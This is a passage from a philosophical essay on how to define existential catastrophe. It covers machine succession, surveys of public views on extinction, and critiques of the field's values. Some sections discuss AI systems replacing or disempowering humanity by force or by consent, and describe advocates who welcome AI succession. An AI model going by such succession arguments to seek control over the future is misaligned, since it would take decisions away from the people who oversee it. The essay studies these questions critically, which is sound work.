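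Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows how someone who judges acts only by the value of their results could explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of what makes a thing valuable for its own sake. Humanity's long history would then be a reason to preserve humanity, but a weaker reason against D than it first appears, because machines that humans built would continue some of that history.

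### Successors who care about the right things

In a 2018 post called "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which machines would make good successors even if they were not trying to do what we want. He treated this as a separate question from whether machines deserve moral concern. A creature that can suffer deserves kindness, but that doesn't mean we should let it decide what happens to everything else. The machines' goals may matter more than their feelings, because their goals would determine how they used the rest of the universe.

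*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later commentary on the post, says Christiano found the comparison between AIs and children misleading. He preferred to compare AIs to powerful corporations, which people also create and which can be mostly indifferent to humans in general.

Christiano illustrated a good successor with a thought experiment. We simulate evolution on a computer until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. We then test whether its members are "nice", which includes whether they would hand over control to another nice civilisation if they were in our position. If they pass, we give them control of the real world. They would share none of our history, but Christiano thought that moral value probably does not depend on the fine details of our civilisation. The commentary fairly points out that the argument relies heavily on the word "nice",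 which is not precisely defined.

Even so, Christiano would strongly prefer to build machines that try to help us, because that keeps our options open. Suppose a handover today has an 80% chance of producing a future worth 100 and a 20% chance of producing one worth nothing, for an expected value of 80. If we could wait safely and learn which it would be, we could hand over only if the successors were good, and otherwise keep a human future that might also be worth 100. Handing over early would then lose 20 points of expected value. That would be a serious mistake, though the loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe on the usual thresholds.

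Whether machines will have good values is partly a factual question. The essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people are pessimistic largely because they picture the stereotype of a machine that wants only to make paperclips. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs to be conscious and to share many of our social and moral concepts because they learn from human data. He would be happy to grant them some control of the future, as he would human children.

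However, an AI can share a human concept without caring about it, just as a con artist can understand honesty well without valuing it. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes this distinction, but adds that human concepts are more likely to shape what an AI wants if it learns them early in its development.

In his 2024 essays on otherness and control, Carlsmith raised a problem for anyone who demands a very close match of values. If a powerful machine with slightly different values would create a future worthless to me, other humans may be dangerous too, since their values might also drift away from mine as they reflected. Someone who rejects D for this reason cannot assume that a human future would be better. Carlsmith also wanted people to treat beings with different values with tolerance and respect for boundaries, and not only ask whose goals will win.

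The opposite worry is that machines that really did pursue the good would create something alien to us. An essay from Forethought replies that the human future is likely to be far from optimal by default, and that human values would change dramatically over long periods anyway. It also suggests a compromise in which current values govern the nearby region of space and machines pursue maximal value farther away. Shiller's small human communities would fit into this arrangement, though a follower of Williams might object to needing the machines' permission to live there.

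### Changing human nature

Transhumanists want to become the successors themselves. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, says their movement advocates using technology to radically transform the human organism, with the ultimate goal of becoming "posthuman". Bostrom shares much of this outlook, and wrote in 2013 that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

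Others consider the transformation itself a loss. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued that human dignity and equal rights rest on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could alter before people understood what they were giving up. Like Bostrom, he discussed *Brave New World*, but he thought its comfortable inhabitants had stopped being fully human. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents choosing their children's genetic traits, arguing that a person designed by others might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life or as her designers' equal.

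Habermas was writing about human embryos, but his objection seems to apply even more strongly to machines whose every trait someone has chosen. Shiller suggests that we could design artificial creatures with gambling problems if that would make their lives better. Someone who shares Habermas's concern would think it wrong to have that much control over another being's character, however well that being's life goes.

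*In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) applies Williams's argument to this dispute. Transhumanists tend to regard species membership as morally irrelevant, and Williams gives their opponents a reason to disagree. But his question about which side we are on has less force when the posthumans are our friends and grandchildren, or ourselves in old age.

Bostrom's claim doesn't commit him to welcoming D. People now alive who became posthuman would keep their memories and relationships, whereas in D they die out. The word "permanently" in Bostrom's claim also narrows his disagreement with Fukuyama, since a century-long ban that later generations could lift would leave a posthuman future possible.

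### How the replacement happens

The table shows each position's verdict on the three variants. Verdicts that depend on welfare are for the case where the machines in the second and third variants live as well as those in D.

| What has to carry on | Machines without experience | Replacement by force | Replacement by consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives, on the total view | Catastrophe, unless they create beings who live well | A great crime, but not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe, perhaps a eucatastrophe |
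| The lives of people who already exist | Depends on how the last humans fare | Catastrophe | No loss |
| Humanity itself | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | A loss, which a large enough gain might outweigh |
| Good values | Depends on what the machines do | Probably a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe if their values are good |

Nobody may know whether the machines have experiences. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever tell. The expected-value test can take this doubt into account. If a machine civilisation is worth 150 when it is sentient and nothing when it is not, an even chance of sentience makes it worth 75. Replacing a human future worth 100 with it is then not a catastrophe. With a 5% chance of sentience it is worth 7.5, and the replacement is a catastrophe even with α at 90%.

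Replacement by unfeeling machines could also be worse than extinction alone. Convergence Analysis points out that other moral agents might evolve on Earth after us or exist elsewhere, and that how bad it would be to lose humanity depends partly on what they would do with our part of the universe. If unfeeling machines spread through that space and kept it, nobody else could live there.

Replacement by force is the hardest case for people who care only about total welfare. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) imagines scientists uploading a religious extremist's mind to a computer. Copies of it make themselves far more intelligent than we are, destroy humanity, colonise the cosmos, and live happily from then on. Under Bostrom's definition, this may not be an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life that began on Earth survives and develops its potential.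 Torres calls this the "Problem of Bad Extinction". Definitions that mention only our species face the "Problem of Good Extinction", because they count humans slowly evolving into wiser and kinder beings as a catastrophe.

On the total view, the violence hardly affects the value of the outcome, because the 320 billion years of life the victims would lose are roughly three parts in 10⁴³ of Bostrom's larger estimate. A defender of the view can still condemn the killing as monstrously wrong, but would have to admit that the outcome might be better than a human future.

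Torres tentatively proposes defining existential catastrophe in terms of our current population and any future population we care about. This gives the expected answers in both cases, but only because we have already decided whom to care about. Shiller might include the artificial creatures, and Williams would ask who counts as "we".

People who judge successors by their values can treat the extermination of humans as evidence that those values are bad. Speaking of Research uses fictional aliens called Gorgons to argue that a species more moral than ours would adopt a rule against interfering with less developed civilisations. If so, machines that exterminate us are probably not good successors. Extermination is not proof of bad values, because the aliens Williams imagined wanted us gone for benevolent reasons.

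Replacement by consent would involve no violence, but it would be complete only if nearly everyone agreed. Shiller's respect for reproductive choice would allow even a single village to go on having children, so under his own rules the replacement might never be complete. If everyone did agree, Cohen could still regret the loss of something irreplaceable, much as people regret the death of a language whose last speakers chose to raise their children in another.

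### Advocates of machine succession

Some people now publicly defend succession. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that no authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. The first reason is a claim about the present and the other three are predictions, so none shows that the result would be good. Sutton thought we could choose whether to take pride in such machines as our offspring or regard them with horror.

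Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in 2025, calls a machine a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new powers and kinds of experience, so a machine without experience would fail his test.

Torres has criticised such views as "pro-extinctionist". In Torres's terms, "terminal extinction" means that our species disappears, and "final extinction" means that it disappears without leaving successors. People who define humanity broadly enough to include machines can promise to prevent final extinction while accepting terminal extinction. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions allow this, though neither author concludes that we should let successors replace us.

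Most public argument about AI and extinction is about whether it will happen, not whether replacement by machines would be a loss. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down opinions from Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, and the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

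The podcast's debate about AI companions was closer to the dispute over D. One guest, Huberman, did not deny that these systems reduce measured loneliness, but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good that the measurements are meant to capture. Similarly, someone can accept that D contains a vast amount of happiness and still question whether it is the future we wanted to protect. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, a larger share than for any other kind of premise. Two guests may therefore both call extinction unacceptable without ever finding out that only one of them would count D as extinction.

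## Whose values the study of existential risk has used

Unstated values matter more in a research field than on a podcast, because governments and donors act on the research. Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk has relied mainly on one set of values, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". Both worked in the field when they first released their paper in 2021, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

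The approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanism here means the view that there is value in exploring posthuman ways of life, which could be far longer and richer than ours. Total utilitarianism adds to the total view's ranking of outcomes a duty to bring about as much well-being as possible. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, we may have to choose whatever we expect to be best for the very long run. Anyone who accepts all three will think that the future could contain an enormous amount of value, much of it in posthuman lives, and that securing it matters more than almost anything else.

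Cremer and Kemp argue that the values of a small group decide what counts as a risk to everyone, because the leading definitions treat the loss of this future as an existential catastrophe and few people hold all three beliefs.

They think this has practical consequences. Natural hazards such as asteroids probably have no more than about a 0.05% chance of wiping us out in a century, whereas Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. On these estimates nearly all the danger comes from human activity, especially new technology, and the obvious response is to stop developing the most dangerous kinds. Someone who would be content with outcome B, the peaceful billion years on Earth, can choose to do that. But under Bostrom's definition, giving up technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe. That leaves riskier options, such as a system Bostrom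 described in 2019 in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones so that the police can stop anyone about to misuse a deadly invention.

This overstates the trap, because under the definition only a permanent stop is an existential catastrophe. A ban that lasted a century, or a permanent ban on one kind of weapon, would still allow technological maturity later. Still, people who disagree about B will disagree about how long a ban should last and how much surveillance to accept to avoid one.

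### Whether the definitions need all three beliefs

Greaves's test works with any axiology, so Evaluators 1 and 2 could use the same formula and reach opposite verdicts on confinement to Earth. The classification doesn't require strong longtermism either, because strong longtermism is a view about what we ought to do. Someone could agree that B loses nearly all the value the future might have had but deny that anyone has a duty to prevent it.

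Cremer and Kemp anticipate part of this reply, arguing that neutral words can hide values instead of removing them. Their example is Ord, who leaves "potential" undefined but devotes much of his last chapter to expansion into space. He also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. They complain that he never explains why humanity would need farming to fulfil its potential. They find Bostrom's open commitment to technological maturity easier to deal with, because readers can see it and reject it.

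That is a fair criticism of how people have used the definitions. It is less damaging to the definitions themselves, because people with other values would reach different verdicts by applying them. The criticism also matters much more for some outcomes than for others. Nobody needs to be a transhumanist to call outcome A, the early painless extinction, or outcome C, the permanent dictatorship, a catastrophe. The three beliefs make the most difference to outcome B, to the replacement by machines in D, and to F, the common-sense utopia that is almost worthless on an unbounded view.

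### How many people hold these beliefs

For philosophers' views, Cremer and Kemp rely on the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which 23.6% favoured consequentialism, the family of theories on which only results make actions right or wrong. Utilitarians are a subset of this group, and total utilitarians are a smaller subset. When David Bourget and David Chalmers ran a new version of the survey in 2020, with nearly 1,800 respondents, about 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. About 32% favoured deontology, which holds that duties and rights also matter in themselves, and 37% favoured virtue ethics. Respondents could endorse more than one theory, so the two surveys are not strictly comparable, but consequentialists were a minority in both.

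However, these questions were about right action, while the definitions of existential catastrophe depend on how good outcomes are. A philosopher who rejects consequentialism can still rank outcomes by total welfare. The share of philosophers who would call B a catastrophe could therefore be larger than the share who are consequentialists, and the share of consequentialists may be a poor guide to it.

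The 2020 survey also asked which kinds of beings have some conscious members, and about 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems. The question matters for Bostrom's largest estimate of what the future could hold, because nearly all of it consists of minds that run on computers. But doubting that such minds could be conscious does little to improve the case for B if we add up welfare. Bostrom's lower bound for biological human life alone is still far larger than what B contains.

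Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association. Ninety per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Because the survey covered only members, it doesn't show how many other people share their views, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept some or all of transhumanism if a survey asked them.

Cremer and Kemp's argument that these beliefs are rare is stronger when applied to the combination of all three. If half of all people held each belief, and the beliefs were independent, one person in eight would hold all three. They describe the beliefs as reinforcing one another, so the real share could be higher than this calculation suggests, but it can't exceed the share who hold the least popular belief.

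### Separating the science from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field's work. Some researchers would study what could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction, and how likely it is. Others would work on "extinction ethics", which asks whether extinction would be good or bad, and on "existential ethics", which asks what forms of society are worth having, now and in the far future. This would help avoid confusion. Journalists often report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, although it also covers catastrophes that humanity survives.

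The proposal works well for A, since people can estimate the probability of extinction without deciding how bad it would be. It works less well for C, because people have to decide which regimes to include before they can estimate the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that takes some existential ethics. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective and that some questions will need both kinds of work. They suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories would reject, which should be easier than agreeing on what humanity's potential is.

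They also want researchers to study the risk to *Homo sapiens* rather than to Earth-originating intelligent life in general, because scientists can observe existing humans and ask them what they want. By this definition, D is an extinction. The definition is clear and easy to apply, but it doesn't keep values out of the science. Someone who regards the machines as humanity's children will think the researchers are measuring the wrong thing.

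Cremer and Kemp's other main proposal is to open the value questions to public deliberation, which they don't think can wait for a long reflection. Citizens' assemblies would discuss which futures people prefer, the field would recruit researchers with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, and policy recommendations would go to deliberative assemblies and wait for wider public approval.

They offer several reasons for trusting the public. Humanity's future belongs to everyone, so anyone who wants to exclude some views needs a compelling argument. Democracies prevent famines, and surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons but strong support for action on climate change. They also think ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the chance of an intergalactic utopia, a trade the techno-utopian approach could recommend.

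They add that diverse groups reach better answers, citing Lu Hong and Scott Page's result that a varied team of problem-solvers can outperform a team of individually better ones. This supports consulting more people about how likely a pandemic is, or how to stop one. It gives much less support to settling values this way, because the problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model all agree on what makes one solution better than another, and people who disagree about B do not.

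An unpopular view can also be true. In 1750, only a small minority wanted to abolish slavery everywhere. Cremer and Kemp concede that how representative the three beliefs are doesn't show whether they are right or wrong. They argue that relying on a single unusual moral theory is dangerous while nobody knows which theory is correct. This is a good reason to hedge, but not yet a reason to let majorities decide, since a majority may be wrong too, and a panel of philosophers from many schools would also be a hedge. A longtermist can add that future people have no vote, so the public's refusal to make sacrifices for them proves little.

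Defenders of the field sometimes answer that concern about existential risk doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Ord, for example, appeals to obligations between generations and to the virtues of a civilisation. Cremer and Kemp reply that such reasons explain why people with many different outlooks should worry about extinction, but not why they should accept strong longtermism. This seems right, and it again suggests that their criticism applies more strongly to B than to A.

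### Peoples who have already lost a world

Even a more representative field might be studying the wrong kind of loss. In 2002, Bostrom classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Only global, terminal risks are existential. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a recession in one country is local and endurable. His example of a local, terminal risk was genocide that annihilates a people, which he noted had happened to several Indian nations. He also wrote that even the worst familiar disasters, such as the world wars and the Black Death, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

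Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods call this callous in *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). They also question Bostrom's complaint that scholars neglect the subject. He had found fewer than 50 papers on human extinction in an academic database, compared with 900 on dung beetles. When they repeated the search in March 2020, they found 100 on human extinction, 2,103 on dung beetles and 7,166 on genocide. They think the field has ignored a large body of work on people destroying one another, including Indigenous peoples' responses to it.

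Many people dread that climate change will bring ecosystem collapse, lost species, economic ruin, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte argues that colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through all of these. In the nineteenth century, the United States moved many Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate, plants and animals were different. Whyte reports that, for many Indigenous peoples, losing access to an important local species in this way is comparable to its extinction. He thinks his ancestors would see the present as a dystopia.

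This criticism could be about the scale of the harm. Whyte quotes an estimate that colonisation killed 50 million Indigenous people in the Americas. The world had roughly 500 million people in 1500, so this would be about a tenth of humanity, though the deaths were spread over generations. Cremer and Kemp give the loss of 10% of humanity as an example of a threshold for "global catastrophic risk", a wider category that includes existential risks. By that standard, the conquest of the Americas would be close to a global catastrophe.

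Even at the corrected scale, it isn't an existential catastrophe as Bostrom defines one. Schuster and Woods argue that genocide does fit his definition, because those who commit it want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth forever, which permanently limits what humanity can be. But his definition requires the limit to be drastic. They quote the activist Winona LaDuke, who says that more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere. If humanity's whole value lay in its variety of peoples, and there had once been 9,000 that counted equally, the loss of 2,000 would have destroyed about 22% of that value, which is below even a catastrophe threshold α of 50%.

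The criticism is stronger if it concerns the choice of humanity as the unit that counts. Greaves's test compares an event with the extinction of humanity. If we replace humanity with a single people, a complete genocide passes the test because it is that people's extinction. Forced relocation could also pass if it permanently took away most of what the people hoped for. Whyte says his ancestors would see a present-day society with "dramatically curtailed collective agency", which is close to Bostrom's phrase about an event that would "drastically curtail" humanity's potential.

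Bostrom's own scheme partly does this. He calls a risk terminal if it would wipe out its targets, or do them such lasting damage that they had far less chance of the kind of life *they* hope for. He therefore judges a persecuted people's loss by their own values. But his definition of existential risk leaves out aspirations and refers only to potential. If it had included aspirations, B would not be terminal for a population that wanted nothing more than the life it had.

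Whyte describes a way of thinking in which people ask what their ancestors and descendants would think of the present, and let the imagined answers guide what they do. Most of the views considered so far leave out the dead, apart from the appeal to sacrifices that earlier generations made.

Counting peoples doesn't make human extinction less important, since it would end every people at once, but it does change how some trade-offs are judged. The 5% of the future's value that would be lost under the strong world government, partly through lost cultural diversity, is an average. A small people whose language and customs disappeared under that government might lose everything it cared about.

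Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) go further in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, concluding that writers on human extinction aim to secure white futures rather than the future in general. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the writers they criticise, disputes their reading in *Bizarre Accusations*. In 2008 he suggested that hunter-gatherers might help humanity survive a collapse, and he says Mitchell and Chaudhury mistook a proposal to hire such people for a plan to enslave them. Motives are harder to establish than which losses a field counts, and the argument about units doesn't depend on them. Bostrom could have had the best of motives and still have chosen a unit that makes the destruction of a nation seem minor.

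### What people say about extinction

Psychologists have collected some evidence about what the public thinks. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then gave other groups an adapted version of Parfit's comparison, asking them to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which gap was greater, and those who chose the gap between 80% and 100% counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

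Parfit's war killed 99% of people, and the researchers lowered the figure to 80% to make recovery more plausible. With eight billion people alive, the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dying is 6.4 billion deaths, and the gap between 80% and everyone dying is 1.6 billion, so someone who counted only deaths would still judge the first gap to be larger.

Different participants read different versions. One was about zebras instead of people, and another was about a catastrophe that left people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, humanity survives for a very long time, without war, crime or sadness, unless everyone dies. The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

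| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the student one 196. The last group had only 71, whom the researchers found through an effective altruism newsletter and social media.

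The top row is the best evidence for Cremer and Kemp's claim that the field's values are unusual. On the basic question, the British public and the people most committed to reducing existential risk differ by 62 percentage points. But when both groups read about a very good future, the difference shrinks to 18 points. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to depend on what people expect or imagine the future to be like, and less on whether they think future lives matter.

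The result does not show that most people are longtermists once they understand the question. Participants who read the version with the good future were also told that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some may have been responding to that loss and not to the happiness of future people. The version also did not mention posthumans or other planets. The future it described is closer to F than to anything in Bostrom's estimates, so the result does not support the transhumanist part of the approach.

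The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes differently, including 34 of the 99 Oxford students who read the basic version. Some of them may have thought extinction was better than a world in which 80% of people had just died, and they are the people whose values differ most from the field's.

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues studied whether people care about future lives as such, with more than 5,000 participants. On the whole, participants thought creating a happy person makes the world better and creating an unhappy one makes it worse, so they did not share the strict person-affecting view. They didn't hold the total view either, because they thought a population needs more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall, and they cared about average as well as total welfare. Some preferred adding suffering people to a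 miserable world if this raised the average. Participants gave more weight to total welfare when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Britain and the United States. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, also surveyed people in China. They asked whether extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, good or neither. In China, 70% said bad, 9% good and 21% neither. In two American samples, 66% and 69% said bad, about 7% good and roughly a quarter neither. The results are similar, but the Chinese sample consisted of 143 people from an online panel, after the researchers excluded 59 for failing an attention check. This is weak evidence about China's 1.4 billion people, and weaker still about Africa, Latin America or the rest of Asia.

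The Americans' strongest reasons for thinking extinction bad were that it would destroy all human progress, that we have a duty to protect future generations, and that people would die in pain. The first is closer to Robert Adams's idea of a shared human project than to Bostrom's calculation of how many future lives would be lost.

Few participants gave preventing extinction the priority that the arithmetic would require. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but said the chance would have to be 30% before prevention should be society's very highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. When Coleman and colleagues asked other Americans to rank eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Its ranking also varied the most.

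These priorities were hard to shift. In one experiment, having people first consider a threat to a city of a million roughly halved the probability of extinction they required, from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how they ranked extinction against other problems. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value made no difference to their priorities. Perhaps they had not learned to apply it, or their priorities rest on something other than expected value, such as a stronger duty to people who need help now.

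### What a survey can settle

A survey can refute a claim about what everybody wants. Around three in ten people in these samples did not call extinction bad, so not everyone agrees that even A is a catastrophe. Surveys can also show which facts an opinion depends on, as these did when the prospect of a very good future changed people's answers.

But the answers depend heavily on the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, which is hard to reconcile with sixth place out of eight. Schubert and colleagues warn that their participants may not have given considered views, since many had apparently not thought about the long term until prompted. This is partly why Cremer and Kemp want people to deliberate together and not just fill in questionnaires.

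The field's values matter most in cases B, C and D, but neither study asked participants whether B would be a tragedy, whether contented subjects would redeem C, or whether the machines in D could take our place. Cremer and Kemp are probably right that few people would call B an existential catastrophe, but this is still a guess.

Even a perfect survey of every living adult could not show whose values *should* count, because somebody has to decide whom to ask before the survey starts. Asking only living adults leaves out children, future people and animals, all of whom have something at stake. Giving each person one vote also favours large peoples over small ones. In a world of eight billion, a random sample of a thousand would include a member of a people of 5,000 in only about one survey in 1,600. Giving each people an equal vote would bring small peoples in, but most of the world's population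 might reasonably ask who chose that rule.

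## Standards that need no full theory of the Good

It would matter less whose values count if people could agree on which outcomes are existential catastrophes without first agreeing on what is good. They might describe outcomes in purely factual terms, count as catastrophes only outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, look for goods that serve almost any aim, or try to keep many futures open. People already agree in this way on smaller matters, as when neighbours of different religions decide to pay for a fire brigade.

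### Definitions without value words

A purely descriptive definition contains no evaluative words such as "good" or "desirable". Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that a definition of this kind might have advantages. One is that existential risk might be easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage openly evaluative language. Greaves is not persuaded, because she thinks scientists could leave the concept evaluative, use it to guide their choice of topics, and then study in more neutral terms the events most likely to fall under it.

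The only purely descriptive definitions Greaves finds equate existential catastrophe with extinction. Her best version is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She includes "premature" because the heat death of the universe will end everything eventually. "Earth-originating" means that people living on other planets would still count as survivors, while unrelated aliens would not make up for losing us. A biologist could apply most of these words without any view about what is good, but Greaves chose them by asking which losses would matter. "Premature" also needs a standard, because someone has to decide what humanity should have had time to do first.

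This definition counts outcome A, the early painless extinction, as an existential catastrophe. It does not count outcome D, the replacement by sentient machines, because the machines are intelligent, sentient and from Earth. Nor does it count outcome C, the permanent dictatorship, because everyone else survives. Greaves thinks this makes the definition too narrow. It also misses climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

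Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, nevertheless propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. They know that Ord and other philosophers use the term more broadly, but they prefer the narrower meaning because critics and proponents in the AI debate switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential", and mostly mean extinction. The proposal would make that debate easier to follow. But usage is a reason for choosing a word, and it doesn't show that C is less bad than A. If donors kept prioritizing whatever the word covered, C would lose funding because of a change in definition.

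Even "extinction risk" depends partly on values, since a risk, as Bostrom noted, is a prospect that someone evaluates negatively. *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology* (2025) tries to define risk precisely enough for computers to reason about it, and its definition also has to refer to something valuable or desirable.

Other definitions use the scale of the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. It follows Ord in defining existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, and treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk. Outcome B, the peaceful billion years on Earth, doesn't fit this scheme easily, because it kills nobody and disrupts nothing but, on Bostrom's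 view, destroys nearly all of humanity's potential. That would make it existential without being catastrophic, unless lost potential itself counts as a harm, which is a value judgement.

A mathematically exact definition can still take its values from somebody. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure how badly an AI system has performed against two reference points. The "baseline value" is what the world would be worth if nobody deployed the system. The "orthogonal value" is what it would be worth if events were unrelated to what people want, as if the world had been arranged at random. Suppose the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A robot that knocks over a vase might lower the world's value to 99.9, which is harmful but hardly catastrophic. A system that undid nearly everything people had built might lower it to 5,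 which is 95% of the way to the orthogonal value.

All of these values come from the preferences of the system's designer, so two designers could score the same events differently. The scale would also be reversed for someone who expects the future to contain more bad than good. A random arrangement of matter probably contains no suffering, so for that person the orthogonal value is higher than the baseline. Greaves's extinction benchmark fails for such people too.

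### Reporting separate endpoints

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints instead of looking for one measure. Human extinction means no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Irreversible civilisational collapse means people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity for a viable civilised future. Permanent disempowerment means humanity has lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people are healthy and prosperous.

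They give each endpoint its own probability and warn against multiplying the three chances of avoiding them, because one disaster can lead to several endpoints. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all three is about 73% if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 70% to 90% if they aren't. Separate figures are also useful to people with different values, since someone who cares only about survival can use the first and someone who cares most about self-government can use the last.

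A reaches the first endpoint. D does too, although Sienicki and Sienicki call extinction existential only on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. They say that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to revise the classification. B seems to reach none of the endpoints, since its people survive, keep roughly today's technology and run their own affairs. F, the common-sense utopia, reaches none either. E, the vast happy civilisation with a minority in agony, also reaches none, because the endpoints don't measure how well anyone's life goes.

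C is harder to classify. Its subjects have no influence, but their rulers are presumably human, so in one sense humanity still decides where civilisation is going. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be distributed among people. They acknowledge that assessing disempowerment involves "normative judgments" about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests they represent.

Greaves gives a general explanation of why this happens. To make a definition more descriptive, a person replaces its value words with a description that they believe picks out the important cases. This can usefully focus attention, but the person has to choose the description using their own values and factual beliefs. Someone with different values or beliefs may find that it leaves out the cases they care about most, as anyone worried about E would find here.

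### Whether "viable" is a factual word

Sienicki and Sienicki set no numerical threshold for collapse, so their standard relies heavily on the word "viable", which they do not define. The word sounds like an engineering term, but it is one only if we can separate the facts it describes from the approval it expresses.

Philosophers have long debated words that seem to both describe and evaluate, which Bernard Williams called "thick" in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, "good" and "bad" are thin because they evaluate something but tell us little else about it. "Selfish" is thick because it normally conveys that an act is bad but applies only if the person put themselves before others in some way.

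The philosopher John McDowell argued that the factual and evaluative parts of a word such as "lewd" cannot be separated, because an outsider with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word could not apply it correctly to new cases from its factual part alone. Some philosophers explain this by saying that evaluative words are "shapeless", meaning that the things they apply to share no factual feature that we could identify without already understanding the evaluation. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, uses McDowell's argument to clarify the view that such concepts are irreducibly thick.

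Others think the factual and evaluative parts of a word are separable even if McDowell is right about the outsider. On Stephan Burton's analysis, "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The facts limit the candidates to instances of putting oneself first, and the evaluation determines which of them are selfish. An outsider who knew only the factual part would misapply the word, but it would still have two parts.

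A linguistic test discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "viable" is less thick than "selfish". It sounds wrong to call taking the last piece of cake selfish and add that you don't mean it is bad in any way, but it sounds fine to call the dictatorship in C viable and add that you don't mean it is good in any way. Used like this, "viable" means little more than "able to last", and whether something is able to last is a matter of fact, apart from the question of how long is long enough.

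But a *viable human future* must be more than "able to last". A few thousand foragers might survive for a million years, and Ord would call that an existential catastrophe if they could never return to farming. To apply McDowell's test, suppose we showed an outsider hundreds of futures that Ord had sorted into acceptable and unacceptable. The outsider might conclude that Ord cares about farming, and would then misclassify a farming society that never developed any science. To get new cases right, they would have to understand what Ord thinks a civilisation is for.

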